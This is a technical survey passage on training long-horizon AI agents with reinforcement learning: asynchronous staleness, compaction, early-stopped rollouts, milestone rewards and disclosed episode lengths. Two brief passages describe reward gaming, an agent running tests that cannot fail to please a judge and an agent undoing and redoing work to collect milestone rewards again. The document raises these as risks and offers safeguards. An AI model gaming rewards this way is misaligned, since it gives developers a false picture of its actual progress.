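Asynchronous training has its own minimum duration, because developers limit staleness, the number of policy updates between the start of a rollout and its use in training. Let d be the highest staleness allowed. Suppose a rollout that takes T hours starts just after the trainer publishes a new version of the model. While it runs, the trainer can make up to d updates using other rollouts. It must then wait, because the next update is the last one that can use this rollout. So d + 1 updates take at least T hours, and if every batch contains rollouts this long, S updates take at least

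S × T / (d + 1)

hours. In effect, d + 1 batches are in progress at once. *VenusRL* (2026) gives the corresponding limit on the number of unfinished rollouts, which is about d + 1 times the batch size. The minimum duration of 1,000 updates is:

| Highest staleness allowed | 10-minute rollouts | 4-hour rollouts | 24-hour rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 7 days | 167 days | 1,000 days |
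| 1 | 3.5 days | 83 days | 500 days |
| 7 | 21 hours | 21 days | 125 days |
| 31 | 5 hours | 5 days | 31 days |

For 10-minute rollouts, the training computation would probably become the bottleneck before this limit does, but for 24-hour rollouts the limit is severe. If the trainer still made an update every 10 minutes, the start of a 24-hour rollout would be 144 updates old by the time the rollout finished.

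More overlap also requires more hardware at any given time. With 512 rollouts per batch and d = 7, about 4,096 rollouts are in progress at once. The example server from the previous section could hold the caches of 16 rollouts of 100,000 tokens each, so holding all the caches at that length would take 256 servers, unless the system moved those of waiting rollouts elsewhere.

A developer can avoid the limit by discarding rollouts that take too long. *K2-Horizon* drops any rollout containing a token with a staleness above 5. This is reasonable when a rollout costs a few cents, but for day-long tasks it would waste a lot of computing and remove the rollouts the developer wanted to learn from.

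*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less wasteful rule, which keeps the rollout but excludes tokens that are too stale from the update. The trainer then never has to wait. But when the weights change during a rollout, the earliest tokens are the most stale. If a rollout lasts 24 hours, the trainer updates the weights every hour, and the staleness limit is five updates, training reinforces only about the last six hours of actions. The agent still works for 24 hours before being scored, but training doesn't reinforce its decisions from the first 18 hours, which probably include the overall plan.

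The developer can also make fewer updates with more rollouts in each. At d = 7, 100 updates with 24-hour rollouts take at least 12.5 days. Larger batches make each update less noisy, but they are unlikely to make 100 updates as useful as 1,000. Another option is to score work before the whole task is finished, which shortens T itself. The next section covers this approach.

### What stale rollouts do to learning

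Policy updates work best on text that the current model would have written. A stale rollout contains choices that an older version made, and the current model might make them more or less often. The usual correction, importance weighting, multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio

ρ = (probability under the current model) / (probability under the version that wrote it)

If the old version chose a command 10% of the time and the current model would choose it 20% of the time, ρ is 2 and the command counts double. A few tokens can have very large ratios and dominate the update, so developers limit them. Piché and colleagues cap the ratio at 5. GRPO normally uses clipping, which replaces ρ × A with

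min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is how far the rollout's score was above or below average, and the clip function moves ρ to the nearest value in the given range. With ε = 0.2, a token from a successful rollout stops influencing the update once the current model is more than 20% likelier to write it than the old version was. A token from a failed rollout stops once it is more than 20% less likely.

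*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested these corrections by training a model of about 1 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, with rollouts up to 32 updates old. The runs with clipping did as well as a run on fresh data. Runs that ignored staleness and runs that used the ratio without clipping both lost several percentage points. On one of two random seeds, the unclipped ratio did worse than no correction.

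Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlashREINFORCE* that even a perfect ratio for each token corrects only part of the problem. The ratio accounts for changes in how often the model takes an action in a given situation, but not for changes in how often that situation comes up. Suppose the old version often opened the wrong file in the bug repair, and the current model rarely does. The batch will still contain many rollouts that continue from the wrong file, and much of the update will train the model to act in a situation it now rarely reaches.

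In principle, multiplying the ratios of all the tokens so far would fix this, but the product becomes useless in long rollouts. If each of 20,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the product is nearly 500 million. Hu and colleagues keep the separate ratios and show that the remaining error is at most

A_max × n² × κ

where A_max is a bound on A, n is the number of tokens, and κ is a measure of how far the model's choices have drifted per token. This is a worst case, and actual errors may be far smaller. But it suggests that a rollout ten times as long could need a hundred times less drift per token for the same guarantee, so the tasks that benefit most from asynchronous training may also be the least tolerant of it.

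Training on stale data can sharply reduce accuracy. *RollVerify* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested pausing unfinished rollouts at each update and resuming them afterward. With Qwen3-8B-Base on math, this cut compute from 98.1 GPU-days to 51.6, but average accuracy fell from 57.3% to 45.9%. The researchers then measured how much each token's probability had changed, cut off the rollout where the change was too large, and had the current model rewrite the rest. Accuracy recovered to 57.2%, using 57.5 GPU-days. This repair would be harder for an agent, because rewriting a transcript from the middle also means restoring the sandbox to its state at that point, and some actions may not be reversible.

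### How much staleness a run can tolerate

The number of updates is a rough guide to how stale a rollout is, because the model may change a lot in one update and very little in another. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, Yao and colleagues found that discarding rollouts by age recovered little of the lost accuracy, while discarding those whose probabilities had changed most recovered nearly all of it. Similarly, Piché and colleagues found that their method had a higher maximum staleness than any of their conventional runs, but its data matched the current model about as well, by a standard measure, as data from a conventional run with 8 updates per batch.

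Some staleness is also avoidable. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) distinguish the updates that happen while a rollout is running from those that happen while it waits in the buffer after it finishes. Discarding surplus rollouts when the buffer gets too full reduces the staleness from waiting. This let them match synchronous performance on math with 47.1% less GPU time, but it can't reduce the staleness that a 24-hour rollout accumulates while it is running.

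Staleness can also limit the learning rate, which determines how much each update changes the model. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and varied how many updates passed before the rollout side received new weights. Doubling that interval roughly halved the highest learning rate at which training remained stable. Somewhat lower rates could delay the collapse without preventing it. If a run with half the learning rate needs twice as many updates, a developer who raises staleness to save time may not save any. However, Song and colleagues used plain GRPO without extra corrections for staleness, and a run whose learning rate is already well below the limit can tolerate more staleness without lowering it.

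Published staleness limits and tests vary widely. *Motif 3* (2026), another model report, allows rollouts to be at most one update old. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists one method that remained stable at a staleness of 128 and another that reached 1,024. The second method comes from *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), which traces failures at high staleness to the later parts of failed rollouts and filters them when they drift too far.

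| Source | Model | Staleness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Motif 3* | Motif 3 specialists | 1 | Limit used in training |
| *K2-Horizon* | K2-Horizon | 5 | Limit used in training |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Up to 8 | Slower early learning, most clearly at 8 |
| Hu and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | About 4 | Stable for 6,000 updates |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | About 8 | Stable for 1,450 updates |
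| *Prompt Dominance* | About 1 billion parameters | Up to 32 | No loss with clipping, in short runs |
| The survey | 1.5–7 billion parameters | 128 | Stable |
| *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* | 1.7–8 billion parameters | 1,024 | Training 1.5 times faster |

The highest figures come from small models trained on math and code problems, with rollouts much shorter than a day. For larger models, the evidence supports a staleness of roughly 5 to 8, so 125 days is a reasonable estimate for 1,000 updates with 24-hour rollouts using current public methods. Leading companies may have better unpublished methods.

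### Training without rollout groups

GRPO brings back some of the waiting that asynchronous training removes, because the trainer can't use a finished rollout until the slowest one in its group has finished. The finished rollouts grow staler in the meantime. If one rollout in ten is a straggler and stragglers occur independently, a group of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using one rollout per task. Its method, SAO, trains a second network (a value model) to predict the final score at each token, and credits each action according to how the prediction changes. If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after an edit, the edit gets positive credit even if the rollout later fails for another reason. SAO compares the predictions before and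 after a tool's output, so it doesn't need predictions within text the model didn't write. It also ignores any token whose ratio ρ is outside a fixed range (0.2 to 4 for coding tasks).

In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, while SAO was stable for about 1,000. Much of that difference came from SAO's rule of ignoring tokens with extreme ratios, because GRPO was also stable with that rule. On SWE-Bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 SWE-bench problems, GRPO with this rule solved 27.0% and SAO solved 29.8%, or 14 more problems. GLM-5.2's developers trained it with SAO, so compaction was not the only reason to give up rollout groups.

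The value model only helps once its predictions are accurate. Hou and colleagues trained theirs on a large amount of data beforehand, but they haven't released that model or the data pipeline. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method without this preparation, using a 4-billion-parameter model that solved math problems with a Python tool. The method was 6.0 percentage points behind GRPO after 100 updates and 1.4 ahead after 500. On math without tools, it was still 1.7 points behind after 500. The paper's solution is to begin with rollout groups and switch to single rollouts once the value model is accurate enough.

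FlashREINFORCE, the method of Hu and colleagues, needs neither groups nor a value model. It makes three changes:

- It compares each score with the average of the whole batch, which contains one rollout each from many different tasks.
- It discards a whole rollout if the current model's probabilities have moved too far, on average, from those of the version that wrote it.
- It gives every rollout the same total weight, regardless of length. Failed rollouts are often longer than successful ones, and if every token counted equally, they would dominate the update. In a test of that alternative, the model's answers grew until 45.3% of them hit the length limit.

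With Qwen3-30B-A3B and a Python tool, FlashREINFORCE averaged 67.1% on three math benchmarks at a staleness of about 8. GRPO averaged 60.3% with the same number of rollouts and a staleness of about 1. When a group-based method was given the same improvements as FlashREINFORCE and both were tested on a smaller model, their scores were within half a point of each other. So the main advantage of dropping groups seems to be less waiting rather than better learning from each rollout.

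A batch average also ignores task difficulty, so a pass earns the same credit on a task the model nearly always solves as on one it solves 2% of the time. That may matter more for long, difficult tasks than for the math problems in these tests. Discarding whole rollouts as a safeguard also wastes a lot of computation when each one takes a day.

### The bias toward fast solutions

Asynchronous training can change what the model learns as well as how quickly it learns. Short rollouts finish first, so the first batches of a run contain too many of them. The *Solar Open 2* developers worried that the model might learn a false connection between length and success. To prevent this, they generate several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, sort the buffer by length and draw from every part of the range. Rejecting rollouts by age alone can cause a similar imbalance throughout training.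 Li and colleagues warn that it removes more of the long rollouts, and with them the harder problems.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, saw what appears to be this kind of bias. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write programs for machine-learning competitions, where running a program can take from under a second to hours. On a text classification task, the average running time fell sharply during training. The model settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. A slower method scored 0.65, so the loss was small in this case.

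Yang and colleagues explain the bias with a simple calculation. If the model chooses approach x with probability π(x) and it takes Δt hours to run, they estimate that the system collects

π(x) × W / Δt

samples of x in W hours. An approach that takes six minutes then has ten times as much influence as an equally popular one that takes an hour. Their correction, the duration-aware gradient, multiplies each action's contribution by its running time, so that Δt cancels. In practice, they divide the running time by the batch average to prevent very large updates.

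This calculation doesn't apply to every asynchronous system. Suppose each worker starts a new rollout whenever the last one ends, and the trainer eventually uses all of them. If the model chooses the fast and slow approaches equally often, about half of each worker's finished rollouts will be slow, however long they take. After the initial period, slow rollouts are no longer underrepresented, so multiplying by running time would give them too much weight. The bias persists if the system stops slow programs at a time limit, discards unfinished work or rejects old rollouts. Yang and colleagues mention time limits as one cause. Developers of day-long training tasks are likely to use at least one of these measures, given how long they would otherwise have to wait.

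With the correction, the model found solutions that took longer to run but scored better. On one task, it switched from logistic regression to gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, and the score rose from 0.62 to 0.67. The best solutions were on average 3.85% better than those from ordinary training. Running times still fell during training, which Yang and colleagues attribute to good programs generally being fast.

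## Learning long tasks without running every episode to the end

With 24-hour rollouts, 1,000 policy updates take months even in asynchronous training, so developers have looked for cheaper ways to teach long tasks. Their methods shorten three different things, which are easy to confuse:

- Context length is the amount of text the model sees at one time.
- Gradient length is the amount of transcript the trainer processes as one piece when it calculates how to change the weights.
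- Reward span is the longest delay between an action and a result that can still affect the action's credit.

Suppose an agent works for 12 hours and produces a transcript of 2 million tokens. The model may never see more than 100,000 tokens at once, and the trainer may cut the transcript into 20 pieces. If the trainer applies the final score to all 20 pieces, the training episode still lasts 12 hours, and an action in the first hour can earn credit for a benefit in the twelfth. If the developer instead stops the agent after two hours and scores its work so far, the episode lasts two hours. Of these three limits, only the early stop changes which delayed benefits the model can learn to pursue. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, draws a related distinction between task length, the context a model can handle and the memory that lasts between sessions, all of which researchers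 tend to call "long-horizon".

Cutting up the transcript is harmless in principle. A basic policy update adds up, over every token the model wrote,

A × ∇ log p(token | text the model saw)

where A is the token's credit and ∇ log p is the change in the weights that most increases the token's probability. The sum is the same for one piece or twenty, provided that each token keeps its credit and the trainer uses exactly the text the model saw during the rollout. *Glasseek* (2026), a training recipe for search agents, meets both conditions by recording the context behind each token and giving all pieces of a rollout the same final reward.

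### Summaries that earn reward

Compaction already shortens the context, but a bad summary can ruin the rest of a rollout. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer models to write better summaries, a method Cassano and Rush call self-summarization in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. When the context reaches a fixed number of tokens, the harness prompts the model to think and then write a summary. The model continues from that summary, along with its plan and a list of remaining tasks. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, so training reinforces summaries that led to success and discourages those that lost important information.

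Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully written summarization prompt thousands of tokens long. That prompt produced summaries averaging over 5,000 tokens, while Composer needed little more than a request to summarize and wrote about 1,000. On Cursor's internal benchmark, self-summarization halved the error caused by compaction, whether compaction was triggered at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. In one test, an early version of Composer 2 (whose training the next section covers) took 170 turns to make the video game Doom run on an unusual simulated processor. During the task, it reduced more than 100,000 tokens to a summary of about 1,000, which listed the changes so far, the errors it had fixed and what was still broken.

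In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the summaries matter by changing the model that wrote them while keeping the same model for the coding work. Success on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% with the worst summarizer to 55.5% with the best, although the average run needed only about one summary.

They also found a problem with credit. Their method uses a value model, and if the trainer handles each stretch between summaries separately, it places the final reward at the end of every stretch. An action early in the task then looks as if it came just before success. Their correction multiplies the credit in each stretch by

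(γλ)^N

where N is the number of tokens the model writes in later stretches, and γ and λ are settings that reduce credit with distance. They set γ to 1 and λ slightly below 1. With λ at 1 − 1/30,000 and 20,000 tokens still to come, the factor is about 0.51. The final reward still reaches the first action, but early actions have less influence on the update.

After this training, GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, solved 66.4% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems, 6.6 percentage points more than the untrained version with compaction. Some of that gain probably came from ordinary reinforcement learning on coding. The developers of GLM-5.2 also used the method.

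Researchers disagree about whether summaries need their own reward. Li, Hou and colleagues avoided one because a hand-designed measure might not reflect which details turn out to be useful. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, also uses only the final reward. *RECAP* (2026) adds a signal that evaluates the effect of each compaction. This could help when a good summary comes before an unrelated mistake, since the final reward alone would penalize both.

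None of these methods shortens the episode, so they don't save the hours that tests and other tools take. Aggressive compaction can make a rollout longer. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that agents took more steps as the compression window shrank. The chance of succeeding in all three attempts also fell faster than the chance of succeeding in at least one, so the agents became less reliable before they lost the ability to solve the tasks.

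### RC3

RC3, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed for web research agents, shortens the context during training without summarizing it. It splits a long rollout into chunks. At each boundary, it keeps the question, the plan from the first step and the last few turns of reasoning, and discards all raw tool output. In deployment, the agent uses its full context. RC3 nearly matched the performance of training on full 128,000-token sequences and trained about twice as fast.

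The speedup is possible because the model's own generation takes up much of the training time. In measurements with a 30-billion-parameter model, rollouts took more than 90% of each training step at 128,000 tokens, and most of that was generation. Tool time grew in proportion to rollout length, and generation time grew faster. In this kind of work, raw web pages and search results made up over 70% of the tokens, and the model had usually restated anything useful from them in its own reasoning.

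A coding agent would probably lose more than a web-research agent from discarding old tool output, because it may need the exact wording of an error message or a file it read an hour earlier. Li, Hou and colleagues give the example of a missing file path, which can make later actions useless. Even in web research, the effects are mixed. In a test without further training, keeping only the latest five outputs raised the score of one specialized research model from 72.0 to 73.5, but lowered that of a general Qwen model from 31.0 to 29.6. RC3 also trains the model under different conditions from deployment, where the agent sees old web pages that were missing during training.

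RC3 shortens the context and the pieces used for training. However, Yang, Wang and colleagues base the reward on a check of the final answer, so the agent still has to answer the whole question before it gets a reward.

### KLong and rising time limits

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) shortened the episode in *KLong*. They trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, a task that can take over 12 hours. They considered reinforcement learning on the full task infeasible, so they used two less demanding stages.

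The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Liu, Ma and colleagues collected thousands of long transcripts from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and cut them into overlapping pieces that fit the context window. Every piece began with the task instructions and the part where the agent reads the paper. Cutting the transcripts shortened the context and the gradient length. The training used no reward, and the examples could show complete strategies lasting many hours.

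The second stage was reinforcement learning with time limits of 2, 4 and then 6 hours. When time ran out, the system stopped the agent and a judge model graded the unfinished code against a rubric of weighted criteria. A larger training run, discussed in a later section, also scores unfinished work.

| Stage | Score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| Basic supervised training | 38.63 |
| Training on split transcripts | 55.92 |
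| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

On PaperBench, a set of 20 papers to reproduce, training on split transcripts raised the score by 17.29 points, while all the reinforcement learning that followed added 6.67. The training on split transcripts also lengthened the average run from 115 turns to 733, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. So before reinforcement learning began, the model was already working for longer than any of its later training episodes lasted. It seems to have learned to keep going mainly by imitating a stronger model, which a company training the strongest model available may not have.

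The table doesn't isolate the effect of the longer time limits, because the model also received more training at each stage. Gains on other benchmarks were small. For example, reinforcement learning raised the number of SWE-bench Verified problems solved from 304 to 314 out of 500.

The time limits affect what the model can learn. With a two-hour limit, an agent that spends the first 90 minutes preparing carefully may score worse than one that quickly writes part of the code, even if the preparation would have led to better work after 12 hours. Training with the six-hour limit can correct some of this, but it can't reward an action for a benefit that first appears in the seventh hour.

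A time limit only works if the scorer can recognize partial progress. *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (2024) studied an algebra problem in which the model had to find a sequence of moves leading to a particular simple form. Useful intermediate rewards were hard to design, so the model could not find solutions longer than the training limit. Setting the limit too high slowed training, and varying it somewhat helped the model solve problems that a simple search had missed.

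### Estimating the unseen remainder

A developer can also stop a rollout early and estimate how it would have ended. The total reward is then

R + V

where R is any reward the agent has already received and V is a value model's estimate of the reward still to come from that point. This is called bootstrapping. In their talk Taylor and Taylor (2026), in *Scaling to Long Horizons*, of the company General Reasoning, recommend it for episodes too long to wait for. In their experience, training normally tolerates up to eight updates of staleness, and a rollout lasting weeks would exceed that. A value model also reduces the noise in the learning signal, which grows with the length of a rollout.

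If the value model V is accurate, an action in the first hour can get credit for a benefit in the twelfth, even if the rollout stops after the sixth. Bootstrapping can therefore shorten rollouts without shortening the period over which rewards count. But V must still learn what happens after hour six. If all its data comes from rollouts that ended there with a score for the unfinished work, it will learn to predict that score rather than the eventual outcome.

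An inaccurate V introduces bias. Suppose two attempts at a 12-hour task both stop after six hours. In the first, the agent has written thorough tests and has a 70% chance of succeeding. In the second, it has a quick partial solution and a 50% chance. If the value model predicts 80% and 60%, both estimates are too high by the same amount, so the first attempt still correctly ranks higher. If it predicts 50% and 60%, perhaps because few earlier rollouts contained such tests, training reinforces the quick solution. More rollouts of the same kind won't fix this, because the error doesn't average out.

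*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this idea, called Contextual Early Reward, on coding agents. The method stops rollouts after a fixed number of turns, and a judge model predicts which were most likely to succeed. The judge uses rubrics that another model wrote by comparing earlier successes and failures on the same task. A criterion might be whether the agent had reproduced the bug or tested its edit. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 51.6% of test problems, compared with 49.7% when trained on complete rollouts, and its training used 52.7% fewer tokens. That saving does not account for the computation needed to produce the earlier rollouts and write the rubrics.

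The result is surprising because the judge was not very accurate. Given two rollouts with different outcomes, it agreed with the tests only about 60–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It probably still worked partly because it can distinguish between failures. The tests give zero both to an agent that found the faulty module but ran out of time and to one that browsed unrelated files, while the judge can give the first more credit.

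A judge like this can also teach a model to look diligent. If running tests earns points, the agent may run tests that couldn't fail. The training run was small, and a longer one would give the model more chances to learn such tricks. One safeguard is to run some rollouts to the end and check whether the estimates still predict the outcomes.

### Milestone rewards

Developers can also reward progress at intermediate points. In moving a program to a new database, for example, the milestones might be copying the data, getting the queries to run and passing the tests. If the developer adds milestone rewards to the final score and counts the total for the rest of the task toward each action's credit, the reward span is still the whole task. If the developer instead scores each part separately, the span shrinks to that part, and an agent copying the data gets no credit for arranging it to make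 the queries easier to write.

Milestones favor the route the developer had in mind. An agent that finds a better solution without copying the data first would miss a reward. It may also collect the same reward repeatedly by undoing its work and doing it again. To prevent this, the developer can define a measure of progress Φ and pay for each change in it, including negative payments when progress falls. Over a whole rollout the payments add up to

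Φ(end) − Φ(start)

so breaking something and repairing it earns nothing. This works only if both payments count toward the same action's credit. If the agent breaks something in one separately scored part and repairs it in the next, the actions in the second part still earn a reward.

In theory, intermediate rewards can help a great deal. If each step of a task succeeds 90% of the time, an agent completes 4 steps in a row 66% of the time, 16 steps 19% of the time and 64 steps only 0.1% of the time. At 64 steps, almost every rollout in a group fails and provides no learning signal. *h1* (2025) proves that in a simplified model of this kind, the number of samples needed to train only on full-length tasks grows exponentially with length. Starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them avoids this exponential growth, and in the model is equivalent to rewarding every step. KLong's rising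 time limits work on a similar principle, but they lengthen the time allowed rather than the task.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Context length | Gradient length | Reward span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-summarization | Shorter | One stretch between summaries | Whole rollout |
| RC3 | Shorter in training only | One chunk | Whole rollout |
| KLong's reinforcement learning | Shorter | Overlapping pieces | 2, 4 or 6 hours |
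| Stopping early with an estimate | Only the part before the stop | The part before the stop | As far ahead as the estimate is informative |
| Milestones added to the final score | Unchanged | Unchanged | Whole rollout |
| Milestones scored separately | Can be shorter | One part | One part |

### An experiment on length alone

Long tasks are usually harder than short ones in other ways too, so it is difficult to tell how much of the trouble in training comes from length. Kim, Cho and colleagues isolated the effect of length in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026, accepted at ICML) by using tasks with the same decision rules and reasoning and varying only the number of actions needed.

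In Sudoku, for example, the agent fills in empty cells. A puzzle with more empty cells takes more actions, but the rules and solving techniques can stay the same. According to the lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, the experiments also covered web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam. The research-summary site labindex reports that the main model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

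Length alone was enough to make training unstable, and performance on longer versions of the tasks could improve for a while and then collapse. Kim, Cho and colleagues attribute this to two problems. The first is that the model rarely completes a long sequence by chance, so it has few successes to learn from. The second is that every action in a rollout gets the same credit, so one wrong number at the end of a 40-cell puzzle discourages the 39 correct moves before it.

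They tried two ways of reducing the number of steps. In one, the agent could bundle several actions into a single turn, such as filling three cells. In the other, they broke the goal into subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 block of the Sudoku. Both made training more stable and improved results on long tasks. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a machine-written summary of the study, adds that letting the model choose how many actions to bundle worked better than fixing the number.

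Bundling actions keeps the agent's incentive tied to the final result, unlike scoring subgoals separately. An agent that fills three cells per turn makes fewer model calls, but its reward still depends on the finished puzzle, so the reward span is the same. Developers of coding agents can get a similar benefit by letting the model write a script that runs 20 commands, while still rewarding it for delayed results.

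### Training short and running long

Models trained with fewer steps also did better on tasks longer than any in training, which Kim, Cho and colleagues call horizon generalization. This is the study's most useful finding for the length gap. In WisPaper's example, a model trained on puzzles with 20–30 empty cells could still solve puzzles with 45.

Training on short tasks can produce large gains on long ones if accuracy per step stays the same as the task gets longer, because small improvements in accuracy compound over many steps. For example, a model that fills each cell of a puzzle correctly 95% of the time completes 20 cells 36% of the time and 45 cells 10% of the time. If training on short puzzles raises its accuracy to 99%, it completes 45 cells 64% of the time, although it has never practiced on a puzzle that long.

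*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a case where training on short tasks didn't carry over to longer ones. After supervised training on four-step workflows, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed all the four-step workflows in testing, but only 25% of those with eight steps and none with sixteen. In part of the test, the researchers gave the model a correct history at each step so that its earlier mistakes couldn't mislead it. Its accuracy after the fourth step was still only 68.8% on eight-step workflows and 50.4% on sixteen-step ones. At 68.8% per step, the probability of getting four more steps right is about 22%, close to the observed 25%. The model was worse at the later steps even with a correct history, perhaps because the longer workflows also had more accumulated files and information.

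*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) argues that researchers should routinely make this sort of comparison, predicting success on a long task from performance on its parts and then measuring how far actual success differs from the prediction. Without it, a failure after ten hours could mean that the agent is bad at long tasks, or just that it had ten hours to make ordinary mistakes.

Some evidence from agents that use compaction is more encouraging. *Beyond the Context Window* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained search agents to summarize their work. On complex searches, the agents improved further when they were allowed more rounds of summarization than in training.

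Training length can also affect how long an agent keeps trying. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared command-line agents trained at lengths from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The agents trained at 4,000 tended to give up too early. Those trained at 16,000 were best at recovering from errors, but sometimes kept changing a working program until they broke it. On one task, the agent trained at 8,000 tokens succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, averaging 13 steps, while the one trained at 16,000 succeeded in 3 of 8, averaging 23. Eight attempts are too few to say much about that task, but the overall results showed the same tendency toward longer runs.

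Sudoku results may overstate how well learning on short tasks carries over to long ones in real work. The board shows everything the agent needs, whereas a coding agent has to remember why it made a change hours ago. A correct number in Sudoku is also correct whether 5 or 45 cells remain. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier theoretical study, links this property to generalization. A model can generalize from nearby goals to distant ones if its best action toward a distant goal is also its best action toward some waypoint along the route.

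Many decisions in long projects lack this property. A tool that takes two hours to build and saves ten minutes per use is worth building only if the agent will use it more than 12 times. An agent that trains only on one-hour tasks never has a reason to build it. WisPaper reports a related limit in the Sudoku experiments, where models handled longer puzzles but struggled with those that required a solving technique missing from their training.

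## What developers have disclosed about episode length

If developers already train their models on tasks that last for hours, it matters less how well training on short tasks carries over to long ones. Their technical reports provide some evidence of whether they do. Most give the maximum number of tokens in a rollout, a few give the maximum number of turns, and very few give how long a rollout takes.

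### From single answers to agents

DeepSeek limited answers to 1,024 tokens when it trained DeepSeekMath in early 2024. A year later, the final limit for DeepSeek-R1 was 65,536 tokens, which made room for longer reasoning about a single question. Open developers who trained agents later in 2025 started with similar limits, but had to fit tool output into them as well.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model, on a mix of tasks that included web research and software repair. According to *INTELLECT-3*, the context limit was 65,536 tokens, and the agent could take up to 200 turns on a software task. The token limit was probably the tighter of the two, since an agent in the illustrative bug repair would reach it after about 28 calls.

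The trainer's memory helped determine that limit. Prime Intellect's first setup could train on sequences of up to 48,000 tokens, but some of the harder tasks needed at least 64,000. Splitting each sequence between GPUs allowed 256,000 tokens but halved the number of sequences the trainer could process in parallel and reduced accuracy. Prime Intellect instead moved some intermediate results out of GPU memory, which allowed 72,000 tokens with almost no loss of speed.

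The staleness rule for INTELLECT-3 also implies a time limit. The system discarded any rollout generated by more than eight versions of the model. An update took about 25 minutes, so no usable rollout could last much longer than 200 minutes.

A rollout can be much longer than the agent's context limit. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), an agent works on subtasks separately and keeps only a summary of each. Its context held at most 32,768 tokens at once, but it could use ten times as many in total. The experiments also included ordinary agents that kept their whole context. After reinforcement learning, an ordinary agent with a limit of 32,768 tokens scored 44.6% on web research and 48.0% on software repair, while one with a limit of 327,680 tokens scored 54.0% and 57.4%. Each agent had the same limit in testing as in training, so some of the gain may come from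 having more room during the test rather than from longer training episodes.

### What the 2026 reports add

NVIDIA generated about 1.2 million rollouts to train Nemotron 3 Super, using 37 datasets. INTELLECT-3's published curves cover about 2.5 million rollouts (about 600 updates of 4,096 each). NVIDIA put software tasks in a separate training stage because, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), software rollouts were much slower and usually needed longer contexts, so they would have held up training on shorter tasks. A single length limit or average for a whole model can therefore hide large differences between stages.

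While training the next version, NVIDIA raised the limit on rollout length from 80,000 tokens to 128,000. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives a batch size of 8,192 rollouts, with 16 per task. At the higher limit, one update could use just over a billion tokens, compared with about 34 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A smaller model in the family had a higher limit of 196,608 tokens but only 1,024 rollouts per update, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026). The experiments in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) used a version of the larger model with a 262,144-token context.

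MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, is one of the few developers to disclose how long episodes take. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports rollouts that last from seconds to hours, use up to 192,000 tokens and can include thousands of actions. Even a thousand actions would leave only 192 tokens for each action and its result, so 192,000 may be the limit on context at any one time rather than on the whole rollout. MiniMax raised its context limits in stages, separately for each kind of task. It also restricted the trainer to finished rollouts from roughly the oldest 30% of the queue, so that quick tasks wouldn't fill the early batches.

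Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has disclosed the longest limit. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on agent tasks at a million tokens, with a system that preserves unfinished rollouts and their sandboxes. codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that generation pauses once a set fraction of the rollouts has finished, and the rest continue in the next round. Saving a sandbox takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it 49, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. Moonshot needed only a few hundred GPUs for an experiment at a million tokens.

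Moonshot created about 51 million sandboxes for training and evaluation. The number of training rollouts must be smaller, because the total includes evaluation sandboxes and copies that graders used to test results without altering the originals.

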